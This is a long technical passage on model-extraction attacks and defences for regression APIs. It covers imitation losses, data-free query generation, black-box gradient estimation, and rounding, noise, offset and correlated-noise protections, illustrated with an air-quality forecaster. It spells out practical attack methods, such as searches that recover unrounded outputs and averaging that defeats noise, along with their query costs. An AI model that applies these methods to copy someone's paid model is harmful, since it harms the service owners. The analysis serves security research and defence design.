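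The losses differ again when the substitute is too simple to reproduce every answer. Suppose it has to make the same prediction for five windows, and the original's answers are 30, 32, 34, 36 and 98. It will learn to predict 46 with squared loss, and 34 with absolute or smooth L1 loss. Squared loss suits an attacker who wants a high fidelity R², which is also calculated from squared errors. The other two are better if the 98 was a one-off fault in the service.

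### Are the answers better targets than the labels?

Labels contain noise that no model could predict from the inputs, and answers contain the original model's mistakes. For a linear substitute, we can calculate which of the two costs more accuracy. Let the substitute have p parameters, let the attacker have n labelled examples, and let s² be the variance of the noise in the labels. A least-squares fit absorbs an average of s² of noise per parameter, so its expected squared error, compared with the average label for each input, is

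p · s² / n

Direct imitation avoids this error because the answers contain no fresh noise. Given p independent answers, a linear substitute copies a linear original exactly. It then has the same mean squared error as the original, b², which further queries don't change. The answers are the better targets when b² is less than p·s²/n.

A linear model that forecasts one pollutant from the 72-hour windows has 433 parameters. Suppose the label noise has a standard deviation of 10 micrograms per cubic metre and the original has a b² of 12, a typical error of about 3.5 micrograms per cubic metre. With the 2,136 windows from July to September, an attacker can expect a squared error of 433 × 100 / 2,136 = 20.3 from label training and 12 from direct imitation. With 7,000 windows, the expected error from label training falls to 6.2, so the labels are better. The two methods give equal error at about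 3,600 windows, or 150 days of hourly data.

This calculation assumes that the average label is a linear function of the inputs, that the noise is independent between windows and has constant variance, that the attacker uses no regularisation, and that the test inputs resemble the training inputs. The independence assumption is doubtful for hourly data. A traffic jam that lasts three hours affects three labels in a row, so the 2,136 labels contain less information than 2,136 independent ones would, and label training does worse than calculated. Regularisation has the opposite effect because it limits how much noise the fit can absorb.

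The attacker can also use both kinds of target:

L = μ (R_s − y)² + (1 − μ) (R_s − R_t)²

This has the same minimum as a squared loss on the single target μy + (1 − μ)R_t. Takemura and colleagues discuss a mix of this kind for their digit classifier and leave the best weight as an open problem. In the linear case, if the label noise is unrelated to the original's errors, the best weight is

μ = b² / (b² + p·s²/n)

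For the three-month attacker, this puts a weight of 0.37 on the labels and lowers the expected squared error to 7.5, below that of either target alone. The gain is smaller if the original model was trained on the attacker's windows, because its answers then contain some of the noise in those labels.

Takamoto, Morishita and Imaoka (2020), in *An Efficient Method of Training Small Models for Regression Problems*, compared the two kinds of target in neural networks. They used absolute error for both, so only the targets differed. The networks estimated the direction of a person's gaze or the angle of their head from a photograph. Takamoto and colleagues added random noise to the labels and averaged the mean absolute error over ten runs:

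| Task | Standard deviation of added noise | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0 | 1.171 | 1.648 | 1.620 |
| Gaze | 5 | 1.383 | 1.712 | 1.664 |
| Gaze | 10 | 1.764 | 1.838 | 1.748 |
| Head angle | 5 | 1.296 | 1.899 | 1.919 |
| Head angle | 10 | 2.009 | 2.186 | 2.179 |

In the gaze task, training on the original model's answers reduced the student's error by 1.7% without added noise and by 4.9% with the most noise, as the formula predicts. For head angles, the answers and the labels worked about equally well as targets. In a simpler test with 100,000 noisy points on a sine curve, training on the answers never beat training on the labels with squared loss. Even the strongest noise raised the squared-loss student's error only from 0.072 to 0.083, so cleaner targets could not help much.

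These students trained on the same examples as their teachers. A model thief can also submit unlabelled inputs, so the number of training examples, n, is limited by the query budget when the substitute trains on the model's answers, and by the attacker's labelled records when it trains on labels. An attacker who wants fidelity doesn't need to compare labels with answers as training targets, because the substitute is meant to reproduce the answers.

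### Losses that discount unreliable answers

An attacker who has labels can check each answer and give less weight to those that are far off. Saputra, de Gusmao and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Knowledge From a Deep Pose Regressor Network*, proposed the attentive imitation loss for this purpose. For each example i, it is

α ‖R_s − y‖² + (1 − α) Φ_i ‖R_s − R_t‖²

Φ_i = 1 − ‖R_t − y‖² / η

Here α balances the labels against the teacher's answers, and η is the difference between the teacher's largest and smallest squared errors on the training data. The weight Φ is near 1 for an answer close to the label and near 0 for the worst answer.

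Suppose the label is 10, α is 0.5 and the teacher's squared errors range from 0 to 100. A teacher's answer of 13 has a weight of 0.91, and the loss is lowest when the student predicts 11.43. An answer of 19 has a weight of 0.19, and the best prediction is 11.44. The second answer is three times as far from the label but has almost the same effect on the student. But this protection depends on the teacher's worst error. If one answer in the training data has a squared error of 10,000, the weight of the answer 19 rises to 0.99 and the best prediction rises to 14.5.

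Saputra and colleagues used the loss to shrink a network that estimates how a car moves from successive camera images. They trained on nine recorded drives, tested on two others and measured how far the estimated path strayed from the true one. These are the results for a student with 7% of the teacher's parameters:

| Loss on the output | Did the student first learn to match a hidden layer? | Path error in metres |
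|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 71.8 |
| Fixed mix of labels and answers | No | 165.2 |
| Fixed mix of labels and answers | Yes | 32.0 |
| Attentive imitation | Yes, with the same weights Φ | 29.0 |
| Teacher itself | | 26.7 |

Most of the improvement came with the hidden-layer training, which a model thief cannot copy because an API returns only the final output. Two larger students, both given ordinary hidden-layer training, provide better evidence for the loss itself. Replacing the labels-only loss with attentive imitation lowered their path errors from 65.3 to 36.5 metres and from 53.7 to 29.8 metres. The loss might help much less without the hidden-layer stage, but Saputra and colleagues did not report a run that tested this.

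The teacher outlier rejection loss of Takamoto and colleagues handles disagreement in the opposite way. If the label and the answer are far apart, it discards the label:

L = (R_s − y)² if |y − R_t| < ε, and √|R_s − R_t| otherwise

To set the threshold ε, Takamoto and colleagues estimate the typical gap σ between labels and answers from the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values barely affect. They then look for the gap at which the expected number of examples in a batch of size B falls to about α = 1:

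ε = σ √(−2 ln(√(2π) σ α / B))

This formula wrongly treats a probability density as a count, so it gives different results in different units. With a batch of sixteen windows and a σ of 0.3 standard deviations of the labels, ε is 0.74 standard deviations. If the labels are instead measured in micrograms per cubic metre, and one standard deviation is 30, σ becomes 9, the expression under the root becomes negative, and the formula gives no threshold. An attacker would do better to rescale the data first or set ε to about 3σ.

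On its own, outlier rejection did about as well as squared loss on the gaze labels, with an error of 1.804 against 1.802 at the highest noise level. The best results came from a student with two outputs, one trained on the labels with outlier rejection and the other trained to imitate the teacher. Averaging the two outputs gave an error of 1.729, lower than the teacher's 1.764. The experiment tested outlier rejection only weakly, because the added Gaussian noise rarely produced extreme labels.

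Which of the two losses is better depends on why a label and an answer disagree. Suppose the label is 100 but the original model forecasts 22. The attacker should discard the label if a sensor fault produced it, but discard the answer if wildfire smoke really did raise the level to 100. The attacker cannot distinguish these cases from a single window, but often can from the next few readings, because a faulty spike tends to vanish at once while smoke lingers.

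Both losses come from distillation and need a label for every example. The air-quality attacker has these labels, but an attacker who has only inputs cannot calculate Φ or the gap |y − R_t|. Saputra and colleagues also tested a loss in which the student estimates the uncertainty of each answer, and this part needs no labels. However, a student trained only on answers can learn which ones are hard to imitate but cannot tell which ones are wrong. None of these losses suits a reconnaissance attacker, because they filter out the original's mistakes.

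### Absolute error, KL divergence and vanishing gradients

In attacks on classifiers, the choice of loss can have a large effect. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied image classifiers with invented images and compared two ways to measure the disagreement between the models. The usual choice in distillation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of class probabilities:

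Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k is the original's probability for class k and q_k is the substitute's. The alternative was the sum of absolute differences between the models' raw class scores, or logits.

An API usually returns probabilities, so the attacker must first recover the scores. The logarithm of each class's probability equals the class's score minus a constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues removed the constant by subtracting the average of the log-probabilities. For scores of 3, 0 and −3, the log-probabilities are about −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05, and subtracting their average of −3.05 gives back the original scores. The method is exact only if the original scores average zero, which was very nearly true of the three networks they checked.

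| Target | Original's accuracy | Absolute error on recovered scores | KL divergence | Absolute error on log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), 20 million queries | 95.5% | 88.1% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 2 million queries | 96.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% | 94.4% |

Absolute error on the recovered scores worked best for both targets. Without the correction used to recover the scores, absolute error did worse than KL divergence on CIFAR-10 (last column). Later data-free attacks such as *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) kept both the absolute error and the correction.

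Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to vanishing gradients. Their attack trains a second network to generate images on which the two models disagree, using the gradient of the loss with respect to each image. As the substitute improves, the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, leaving the second network less to learn from. They measured a slower decline with absolute error, but it remains their hypothesis that smaller gradients lead to lower accuracy.

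Part of the argument carries over to regression. When an attacker searches for an input x that increases the disagreement, the gradients are

- squared loss: 2 (R_s − R_t)(∇R_s − ∇R_t)
- absolute loss: ±(∇R_s − ∇R_t)

The gradients of the squared and absolute losses with respect to the query both shrink as the slopes of the two models become more alike. The squared loss's gradient shrinks faster because it is also proportional to the difference between the models' outputs. If the outputs differ by 0.01, its gradient is 2% as large as that of the absolute loss.

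But KL divergence can also have a tiny gradient when the substitute's scores are far from the original's, a weakness that regression losses do not share. If the original's scores for two classes are 10 and 0 and the substitute's are 15 and 0, both models give the first class a probability above 99.99%. The gradient of the KL divergence for each score is then less than 0.0001, although one score is off by 5. Squared loss on a regression output with an error of 5 has a gradient of 10. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, which further weakens the case against squared loss.

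Small gradients are even useful at the end of the substitute's own training, because they let its predictions converge. An attacker could therefore use absolute loss to search for inputs and squared or Huber loss to train the substitute.

### How can an attacker without real data invent inputs?

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random, but the attacker needs to know roughly what real inputs look like. If the forecasting API accepts temperatures in degrees and gas-sensor readings in the hundreds, random numbers between 0 and 1 cover only near-freezing temperatures and gas readings far below the real ones. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, point out that earlier data-free attacks avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker's inputs were already on the original model's scale. They instead drew each input from a normal distribution, with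 its mean and variance taken from public statistics such as those for body weight. On all four of their medical and census datasets, this produced more accurate and more faithful copies than drawing values uniformly between a known minimum and maximum. The targets were classifiers, but the method does not depend on that.

Random inputs spend many queries where the substitute already agrees with the original. Kang and Kang proposed a more selective method for regression in 2021, which Zhou and Chiam describe as the first data-free distillation method for regression. A generator, which is a network that turns random numbers into inputs, trains in alternation with the student. The generator's loss is

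−(R_t(x) − R_s(x))² + β‖x‖² + γ R_s(x)²

so it learns to produce inputs on which the models disagree, while the two penalties discourage extreme inputs and predictions. The student then learns to match the teacher on those inputs and on some purely random ones.

Zhou and Chiam found that the generator tended to produce inputs in one or two tight clusters and left the rest of the input space unexplored. They replaced it with a direct search that starts from a random input and takes two small steps in the direction that increases the squared disagreement. These steps keep the result close to its starting point, so different starting points lead to different inputs.

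They compared the methods on seven public tables of data. The teachers had one hidden layer of 500 units and trained on 5,000 real examples, while the students had 25 or 50 hidden units and trained on invented inputs. The results for 50 units are root-mean-square errors against the labels, in standard deviations:

| Dataset (inputs) | Teacher | Random inputs | Generator | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
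| Compactiv (21) | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Cpusmall (12) | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| CTScan (384) | 0.103 | 0.198 | 0.146 | 0.132 |
| Indoorloc (520) | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Mv (10) | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Pole (26) | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| Puma32h (32) | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.252 |

Random inputs did surprisingly well. On four of the seven datasets, the student's error was at most 7% above the teacher's, and on Puma32h it was slightly below. The choice of method mattered most for CTScan, where direct search raised R² from about 0.961 to 0.983, compared with 0.989 for the teacher. The generator did best on Pole. It depended on the added random inputs, and without them its error on Indoorloc rose from 0.102 to 0.155, while the error for direct search rose only from 0.089 to 0.091.

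Zhou and Chiam used real data that an attacker might not have. They rescaled the inputs with its means and standard deviations, and they used real validation examples to choose the best version of each student model. An attacker without the data could approximate the rescaling from public statistics but would have to choose the final version without those examples.

The methods did much worse on images. Zhou and Chiam trained a teacher network to estimate the value of a handwritten digit as a number, and its mean absolute error was 0.157. The students' errors were 1.179 with direct search, 1.554 with random inputs and 2.422 with the generator, while always guessing 4.5 gives about 2.5. A 72-hour air-quality window resembles an image in that neighbouring values depend on each other, so values drawn separately for each hour do not form a plausible sequence.

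### What does it cost to do without the original's gradients?

The generator and the direct search on the seven tables both use the teacher's gradient, ∇R_t, which the owner of a model can calculate from its parameters. An attacker with black-box access has to estimate it from answers. The forward-differences method moves the input a small distance h in a random direction u and measures how the answer changes:

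(R_t(x + hu) − R_t(x)) / h

This gives the slope in one direction and takes two queries. An estimate from m directions takes m + 1 queries, and a separate slope for each of the forecaster's 432 inputs would take 433. The attacker can compute the substitute's gradient without any queries.

Truong and colleagues found that very rough estimates are good enough. With one random direction per estimate, 71% of their queries went directly into training the substitute, compared with 31% for ten directions. Their attack reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. The estimates still needed to have the right direction, since accuracy never exceeded 20% when they were randomly reversed half of the time.

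Zhou and Chiam had no reason to count queries, because people distilling their own model can run it as often as they like. Their training used 2,000 rounds of ten batches, each with 50 searched and 50 random inputs, so it needed 2 million answers from the original model. Estimating the gradient from one direction at each of the two search steps would add another 4 million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, these 6 million queries would have cost $3,000, to copy a model trained on 5,000 examples. A shorter run would probably achieve much of the same accuracy, but the published results do not show how much.

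In their protein experiment, Zhou and Chiam treated the teacher as a black box, like the online prediction services that many biologists use, and trained the student without using the teacher's gradients. The teacher was a support vector machine that predicts a protein's solubility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the proportions of its 20 amino acids. They searched for training inputs with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate inputs and keeps the better ones. The root-mean-square error was 0.250 for the teacher, 0.287 for a student trained on random proportions and 0.267 for one trained on searched inputs, so the search closed about half of the gap between the first student and the teacher.

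Zhou and Chiam make these errors look smaller than they are by comparing them with the error of about 0.43 from random guesses between 0 and 1. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.32, so R² is at most roughly 0.4 for the teacher, 0.3 for the searched inputs and 0.2 for the random ones. The search also ran for 25 iterations, each needing new answers for every candidate, so with 50 candidates it would take 1,250 queries for each batch of training inputs.

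Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, found a way to search without any additional queries. They train two substitutes on the same answers and look for inputs on which the substitutes disagree with each other. The attacker can calculate both gradients exactly and queries the original only after choosing an input. By the triangle inequality,

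|R_s1 − R_s2| ≤ |R_s1 − R_t| + |R_s2 − R_t|

so if the substitutes' forecasts are 10 micrograms apart, at least one of them is 5 or more away from the original's answer. In tests on image classifiers, the resulting gradients were closer to the true ones than those from forward differences. The inequality holds for numeric outputs too, so the method should work for regression, at the price of training a second substitute. It will miss any input on which both substitutes make the same mistake.

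An attacker with real but unlabelled windows can use the same idea without inventing inputs. They would train two substitutes from different random starts on a few hundred answers, run both on all the remaining windows, and submit the windows where the two forecasts differ most.

### Queries from conditions the attacker has not seen

No loss can recover behaviour that none of the answers reflect. Suppose heating raises pollution in cold weather, so the original forecasts 40 at any temperature above 15°C and 3 more for each degree below that. An attacker who submits only summer windows receives 40 every time. A substitute that always predicts 40 then has zero squared, absolute and Huber loss on those answers, but its prediction is 30 too low at 5°C. Queries at 5°C and 10°C return 70 and 55, which is enough to find both the slope and the temperature below which the forecast starts to rise.

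Truong and colleagues measured how much the choice of inputs matters for image classifiers by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy on other sets of images. Similar photographs gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy, while house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%. The effect depends on the task, since even random noise was enough for 84% accuracy when the original classified house numbers.

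The air-quality attacker could use the 2,136 queries that cover every hour from July to September to cover a whole year instead, at one window every four hours. Neighbouring hourly windows overlap so much that their answers are partly redundant. The extra windows could come from an earlier year or another station. Subtracting 20 degrees from summer temperatures is a poorer substitute for winter data, because the humidity and gas readings would still be those of summer.

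An attacker may also be able to generate realistic inputs from general knowledge. *Attackers Can Do Better* used a publicly available image generator to produce 45,000 pictures for an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and reports the first effective data-free attack to use fewer queries than the original model had training examples. "Data-free" here means only that the attacker collected no images, since the generator had already been trained on a vast number of them. A weather simulator could similarly generate inputs for copying a forecasting model, if it produced all six readings.

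The same study found that attackers whose data is simpler than the original model's tend to overestimate how well their copy works. Someone who tests a copy only on summer windows could also overestimate it.

### Extending a time series with the original's forecasts

Takemura and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, using the model's own forecasts as inputs. An attacker whose record ends on 30 June submits its last 72 hours and receives a forecast for the first hour of 1 July. They add this forecast to the record, drop the oldest hour and submit the new 72-hour window. Repeating this 2,208 times would produce an artificial record up to the end of September and cost just over a dollar at the 2016 price. The forecasts can be reused this way because they contain the same six quantities as the inputs.

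If the artificial record were accurate, the attacker would be as well off as one with real data from April to September. But each forecast contains an error, and the next forecast builds on it. Suppose that a fraction φ of any error carries over to the next hour and that the original always forecasts 0.1 degrees too high. The total error after k hours is

0.1 × (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(k−1))

It levels off at 2 degrees with φ = 0.95 but reaches 221 degrees by the end of September with φ = 1. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel, but with φ = 1 and a typical error of 1 degree per hour, they would still add up to about 47 degrees.

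If the forecaster is stable, the artificial record instead settles into a constant level or repeats the same day, and further queries add almost nothing. With φ = 0.95, a temperature 5 degrees above normal on 30 June is only 0.1 degrees above normal three days later, and the forecasts leave out the random gusts and showers that keep real weather varying. The windows also contain no date, so the original has no direct information that the artificial record should be moving from June into July.

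The accumulated error matters only if the attacker treats the artificial record as a measurement of real events. For direct imitation, each answer is a correct target for the window that produced it, no matter how much that window differs from the real July. The teacher-bounded loss becomes a form of direct imitation here, because the original's answer also serves as the label. Many short extensions from different real windows would therefore be more useful than one long one. An attacker could extend each real window by a day and add random variation to every forecast, so that the resulting windows stay plausible and different from one another.

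## How well do rounding and noise protect an API that returns numbers?

A provider can round the answers its API returns or add noise to them without changing the model itself. Honest customers also get these less accurate answers, so the protection has to outweigh the loss of accuracy. Independent noise and moderate rounding usually fail this test, because an attacker who fits a model to many answers averages the errors out. Errors that follow a pattern across answers protect the model better, provided the attacker has no true values to check them against.

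### Rounding

A resident who wants to know whether nitrogen dioxide will exceed a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre doesn't need decimals, but a planner comparing two scenarios may. In the traffic model from the equation-solving example, 4.1 x_1 − 2.9 x_2 + 30.2, reducing traffic from 8 to 7.6 at a wind speed of 2 lowers the forecast from 57.2 to 55.6. An API that rounds to the nearest 10 returns 60 in both cases.

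If the API rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ, each answer is off by up to Δ/2 in either direction. When the answers range over many multiples of Δ, these errors are spread almost evenly and have a variance of Δ²/12. They are also only weakly related to the inputs, so they look like independent noise to someone fitting a model.

Suppose a linear forecaster with 433 parameters has the same R² as Takemura and colleagues' original model, 0.8992, and nitrogen dioxide has a standard deviation of 30. The forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error is then 9.5 micrograms per cubic metre. An attacker fits a linear substitute to 2,136 rounded answers. The expected squared difference between the two models is p·s²/n, as for label noise, with s² = Δ²/12:

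| API rounds to the nearest | Customer's typical error | Typical difference, substitute and original | Substitute's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

With the coarser rounding, the stolen copy forecasts better than the paid service, because the attacker's fit cancels most of the rounding error that customers receive in full with every answer. The same is true of any independent noise once a linear attacker has more answers than parameters.

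For a smooth non-linear model, rounding errors cancel locally where the forecast rises through several rounding steps, because neighbouring answers err in both directions. Where the forecast is nearly flat, neighbouring answers may all have the same error, so averaging doesn't help. But the attacker can still search for the points where the rounded answer changes, and at those points the attacker knows the unrounded answer exactly.

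In the traffic model with a wind speed of 2, the API returns 45 at a traffic level of 5 and 46 at 5.2. The unrounded forecast is exactly 45.5 somewhere between these two levels. By halving the interval 20 times, as in the search for thresholds in regression trees, an attacker can find an input where the forecast is within a millionth of 45.5. Three such searches in different places take about 60 queries in all and give three nearly exact equations for the three unknowns. The provider can block this by rounding the inputs as well. If the API rounds traffic levels to two decimal places, the attacker knows the forecast at the crossing only to within about 0.04.

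Rounding stops attacks that depend on tiny differences between answers, such as those that recover ReLU networks. Rounding to very wide steps also works, but an API that returns only "low", "moderate" or "high" no longer gives its users numerical predictions.

### How repeated queries remove noise

Rounding always returns the same answer to the same query. If the provider adds fresh noise to every answer, the attacker can send the same query r times and average the answers. The independent errors partly cancel, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √r. A standard deviation of 1 falls to 0.1 after 100 queries and to 0.01 after 10,000.

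A linear model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns. To solve for them from answers accurate to about 0.01, the attacker repeats eleven different queries 10,000 times each, or 110,000 queries in total. At Google's minimum price in 2016, that would have cost $55.

Adding noise before rounding can protect a model less than rounding alone. If the original model's answer is 45.3, rounding alone always gives 45, and repeating the query reveals nothing more. If the provider first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and then rounds, the API sometimes returns 44, 46 or 47, and the average over many repeats comes within 0.003 of 45.3. A provider who wants both can avoid this by rounding first and adding the noise afterwards.

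The provider can counter averaging by returning the same noisy answer whenever the same query comes in, either by storing past answers or by calculating the noise from the input and a secret key. Exact repeats then give the attacker no new information. However, an attacker can change one of the 432 readings in a window by 0.01 degrees, which makes it a new query with new noise but hardly changes the forecast. The provider can respond by rounding the inputs before calculating the noise, so that near-copies get the same noise.

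Even with this defence, the attacker can still fit a model to queries that are far apart. For the ten-input linear model, 110,000 distinct queries with noise of size 1 give an expected squared error of 11 × 1² / 110,000 = 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01. This is the same precision as before from the same number of queries, without repeating any of them. A typical error of 0.1 requires only 1,100 distinct queries.

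The provider could use the same error for larger groups of inputs, which would leave the attacker fewer independent errors to average. If all inputs share one error, the noise is a constant offset added to every answer.

### Query flooding and the High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that relies on averaging and a defence against it. For a linear model with n inputs, the query-flooding attack sends n + 1 independent queries r times each, averages the answers to each query and solves for the coefficients. It targets services that use differential privacy, a standard that requires enough noise to hide the influence of any single training record. A parameter called the privacy budget, ε, sets the amount of noise, and a smaller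 budget means more noise.

The defence, the High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism, processes queries in groups:

1. It pools the queries from all users, sorts them at random into groups of n + 1, and fills any incomplete group with random queries.
2. It gives each input of the model a distortion degree between 1 and a chosen maximum, based on how important the input is for prediction.
3. For each group, it looks for privacy budgets that add as little noise as possible while still allowing the coefficients an attacker would calculate from that group to be wrong by the chosen degree.
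4. It adds Gaussian noise to the query itself, runs the model on the altered query, and adds more noise to the result.

The printed formula gives the most important input the least distortion, but the worked example gives it the most, so it is unclear which rule the experiments followed.

The extraction errors are mean squared differences between the attacker's model and the original. The protected results are for 20,000 queries:

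| Dataset (inputs) | Unprotected, 1,000 queries | Unprotected, 20,000 queries | Protected, ε = 5 | Protected, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestfires (13) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| GeoOriginal (68) | 0.014 | 0.013 | 16.2 | 14.9 |
| UJIIndoor (529) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

The unprotected columns don't show that flooding removes noise, because those linear models returned answers without noise. With n + 1 exact answers, the coefficients should have been recovered with almost no error, so the remaining error of about 0.5 on Forestfires must have another source, such as nearly dependent queries that magnified tiny numerical errors. The only evidence that flooding removes noise comes from Li and colleagues' tests on classifiers with an earlier differential-privacy defence. In those tests, the extracted model agreed with the original on 61% to 67% of test inputs after 1,000 queries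 and on 88% after 20,000.

The protected errors of 14 to 16 are much worse than an attacker would get with no model at all. The researchers normalised the data, so always predicting the mean would have given a squared error of about 1 or less, whether they scaled each quantity to a range of 0 to 1 or to a standard deviation of 1. The attacker would have noticed such large errors and tried another method.

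An attacker would naturally use ordinary least squares. Customers of the protected service received answers with a mean squared error of at most about 0.45, at budgets between 0.2 and 1. If the noise averages zero and is independent between answers, fitting the 530 parameters of the UJIIndoor model to 20,000 such answers should give a squared error of about 530 × 0.45 / 20,000 = 0.012. The noise on the inputs does not change this, because a linear model turns it into ordinary noise on the output. Varying the amount of noise from group to group does not help either, although Li and colleagues identify identically distributed noise as the root cause of the vulnerability. The average of independent errors with mean zero still converges to zero when their variances differ, as long as the variances stay bounded.

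This calculation conflicts with the experiment, in which the attacker's error stayed roughly constant as the number of queries grew. Perhaps the noise did not average to zero, or the implementation shared noise between answers in a way that isn't described. A test with least squares would show whether the mechanism protects a linear model or only blocks one method of solving for it.

The defence delays answers as well as making them less accurate, because the provider runs a genetic algorithm for every group of queries, improving 25 candidate sets of budgets over 150 rounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for models with many inputs in time-sensitive services. They also say that the mechanism does not easily extend beyond linear and logistic regression, so it could not protect the LSTM forecaster.

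### Comparing defences at equal cost

Returning pure noise would protect a model but make the API useless to honest customers, so a defence should be judged by its effect on them as well as by the extraction error it causes. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed Model Privacy, a statistical framework that takes both into account. It was later published in a statistics journal (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2026, *Model privacy*).

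The framework measures a defence by two quantities. Utility loss is the average squared error that the defence adds to the answers:

U = E[(1/n) Σ (answer_i − R_t(x_i))²]

The privacy level is the attacker's expected squared error after n queries:

PL = inf over attacks, sup over originals, of E‖R_s − R_t‖²

For each attack under consideration, the attacker looks at the error on the original in a given class that is hardest to copy with that attack, and chooses the attack for which this error is lowest. A provider should compare defences only at the same utility loss and prefer the one with the highest privacy level. Wang and colleagues liken this to hypothesis testing, where statisticians fix the rate of false alarms and then choose the test most likely to detect a real effect.

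Their clearest result concerns an attacker who uses nearest neighbours, which means predicting the average of the k answers closest to the new input. The original can be any function with smoothness 1: if two inputs are a distance δ apart, the answers differ by at most a constant times δ. With d inputs, each between 0 and 1, the attacker's squared error has these orders of magnitude:

| Defence | Attacker's squared error | d = 2, U = 0.01, n = 10,000 |
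|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−2/d) or less | 0.0001 |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | 0.001 |
| Constant offset | U | 0.01 |

The last column ignores constant factors. Ten thousand queries spread over a unit square are about 0.01 apart. Without a defence, the attacker copies the nearest answer, which is wrong by about 0.01, for a squared error of 0.0001. With independent noise, the attacker does better by averaging the k nearest answers. This reduces the squared error from noise to 0.01/k, but the neighbours lie up to about √(k/10,000) away, which adds a squared error of k/10,000. The two errors are equal at k = 10, where each is 0.001.

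Independent noise with a typical size of 0.1 therefore raises the attacker's squared error from 0.0001 to 0.001, which is a tenth of the squared error in the answers. The attacker could get back to 0.0001 by sending a million queries instead of 10,000. More queries don't remove a constant offset of 0.1, because the attacker learns the original model plus the offset. Wang and colleagues prove that, against nearest neighbours, no defence with the same utility loss can beat a constant offset by more than a constant factor.

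These rates are of little use for a forecaster with 432 inputs. With 10,000 queries and no defence, n^(−2/432) is 0.96, which suggests that nearest neighbours would learn almost nothing. An attacker would use a method that exploits more of the forecaster's structure. If the original and the substitute are both linear, the attacker's squared error is zero without a defence, of order U/n with independent noise and of order U with a constant offset, so the ranking of the defences is the same.

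### How a few labels remove an offset

The attackers in this theory have only the API's answers, but an attacker who also has labels can estimate the offset from the average difference between answers and labels. If a label typically differs from the original model's forecast by 9.5 micrograms per cubic metre, 100 independent labels are enough to estimate the offset to within about 1 microgram per cubic metre. In the air-quality experiment, the attacker had a label for every window, so a constant offset would have given almost no protection.

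An attacker without labels has a harder task. The provider could give each account a different random offset. An attacker with several accounts would see that the answers disagree and could average them, but would need 100 accounts to reduce a typical offset of 10 to a typical error of 1.

Two defences with the same utility loss can also harm customers by different amounts. Suppose an epidemiologist averages 720 hourly forecasts to estimate a month's exposure to nitrogen dioxide. Independent noise of size 10 changes the monthly average by about 0.4, while a constant offset of 10 changes it by 10. Averaging removes independent noise for this customer just as it does for an attacker. The two defences may be equally bad for customers who look at one forecast at a time, but the constant offset is far worse for anyone who averages answers than its utility loss suggests.

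Wang and colleagues tested a version of the offset, called Misleading Shift, on a hate-speech detector that returns the probability that a comment is toxic. Without a defence, an attacker needed only 1,000 queries to train a copy with 85% accuracy, although the original had trained on more than 100,000 comments. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities hardly slowed the attacker. Misleading Shift adds a constant δ to the logarithm of the probability of whichever class is most common in the queries, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Copies trained on these answers assigned nearly every comment to one class.

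With two classes, though, the shift doesn't change how the comments rank by toxicity. If δ = 2 and "normal" is the common class, a toxicity of 0.6 becomes 0.17 and 0.5 becomes 0.12. A copy that reproduces the shifted values exactly will call both comments normal if it keeps the usual threshold of 0.5. If the attacker lowers the threshold to 0.12, the copy makes the same decisions as the original. The attacker would need some labelled comments to find that threshold, but far fewer than they would need to train a detector.

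### Noise with a long memory

Long-range correlated noise lies between independent noise and a constant offset. The correlation between two errors falls slowly with the distance between them, roughly as distance^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, errors that are 1,000 answers apart still have a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging 10,000 such errors reduces their variance only to about 40% of its original value, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01% for independent errors.

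Wang and colleagues show that, for originals with smoothness 1, the attacker's squared error falls as n^(−γ) with this correlated noise and as n^(−2/(d+2)) with independent noise of fixed size. Correlated noise is therefore the better defence when γ is below 2/(d + 2), which is 0.5 for two inputs. With two inputs, halving the squared error takes four times as many queries under independent noise and 1,024 times as many under correlated noise with γ = 0.1.

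This result does not depend on knowing how the attacker trains a substitute, which is an important advantage. But if the errors depend only on the order of the answers, most of the lasting damage is to the substitute's average level, while its shape is much easier to recover. Consider a linear model with one input. The error in the fitted slope is

Σ (x_i − x̄) e_i / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where e_i is the noise in answer i. If the attacker sends the queries in random order, neighbouring answers have similar errors but unrelated inputs, so the positive and negative terms in the numerator cancel. The variance of the slope's error then falls as 1/n, just as with independent noise. Only the intercept keeps the stubborn error, and a few labels can correct an intercept.

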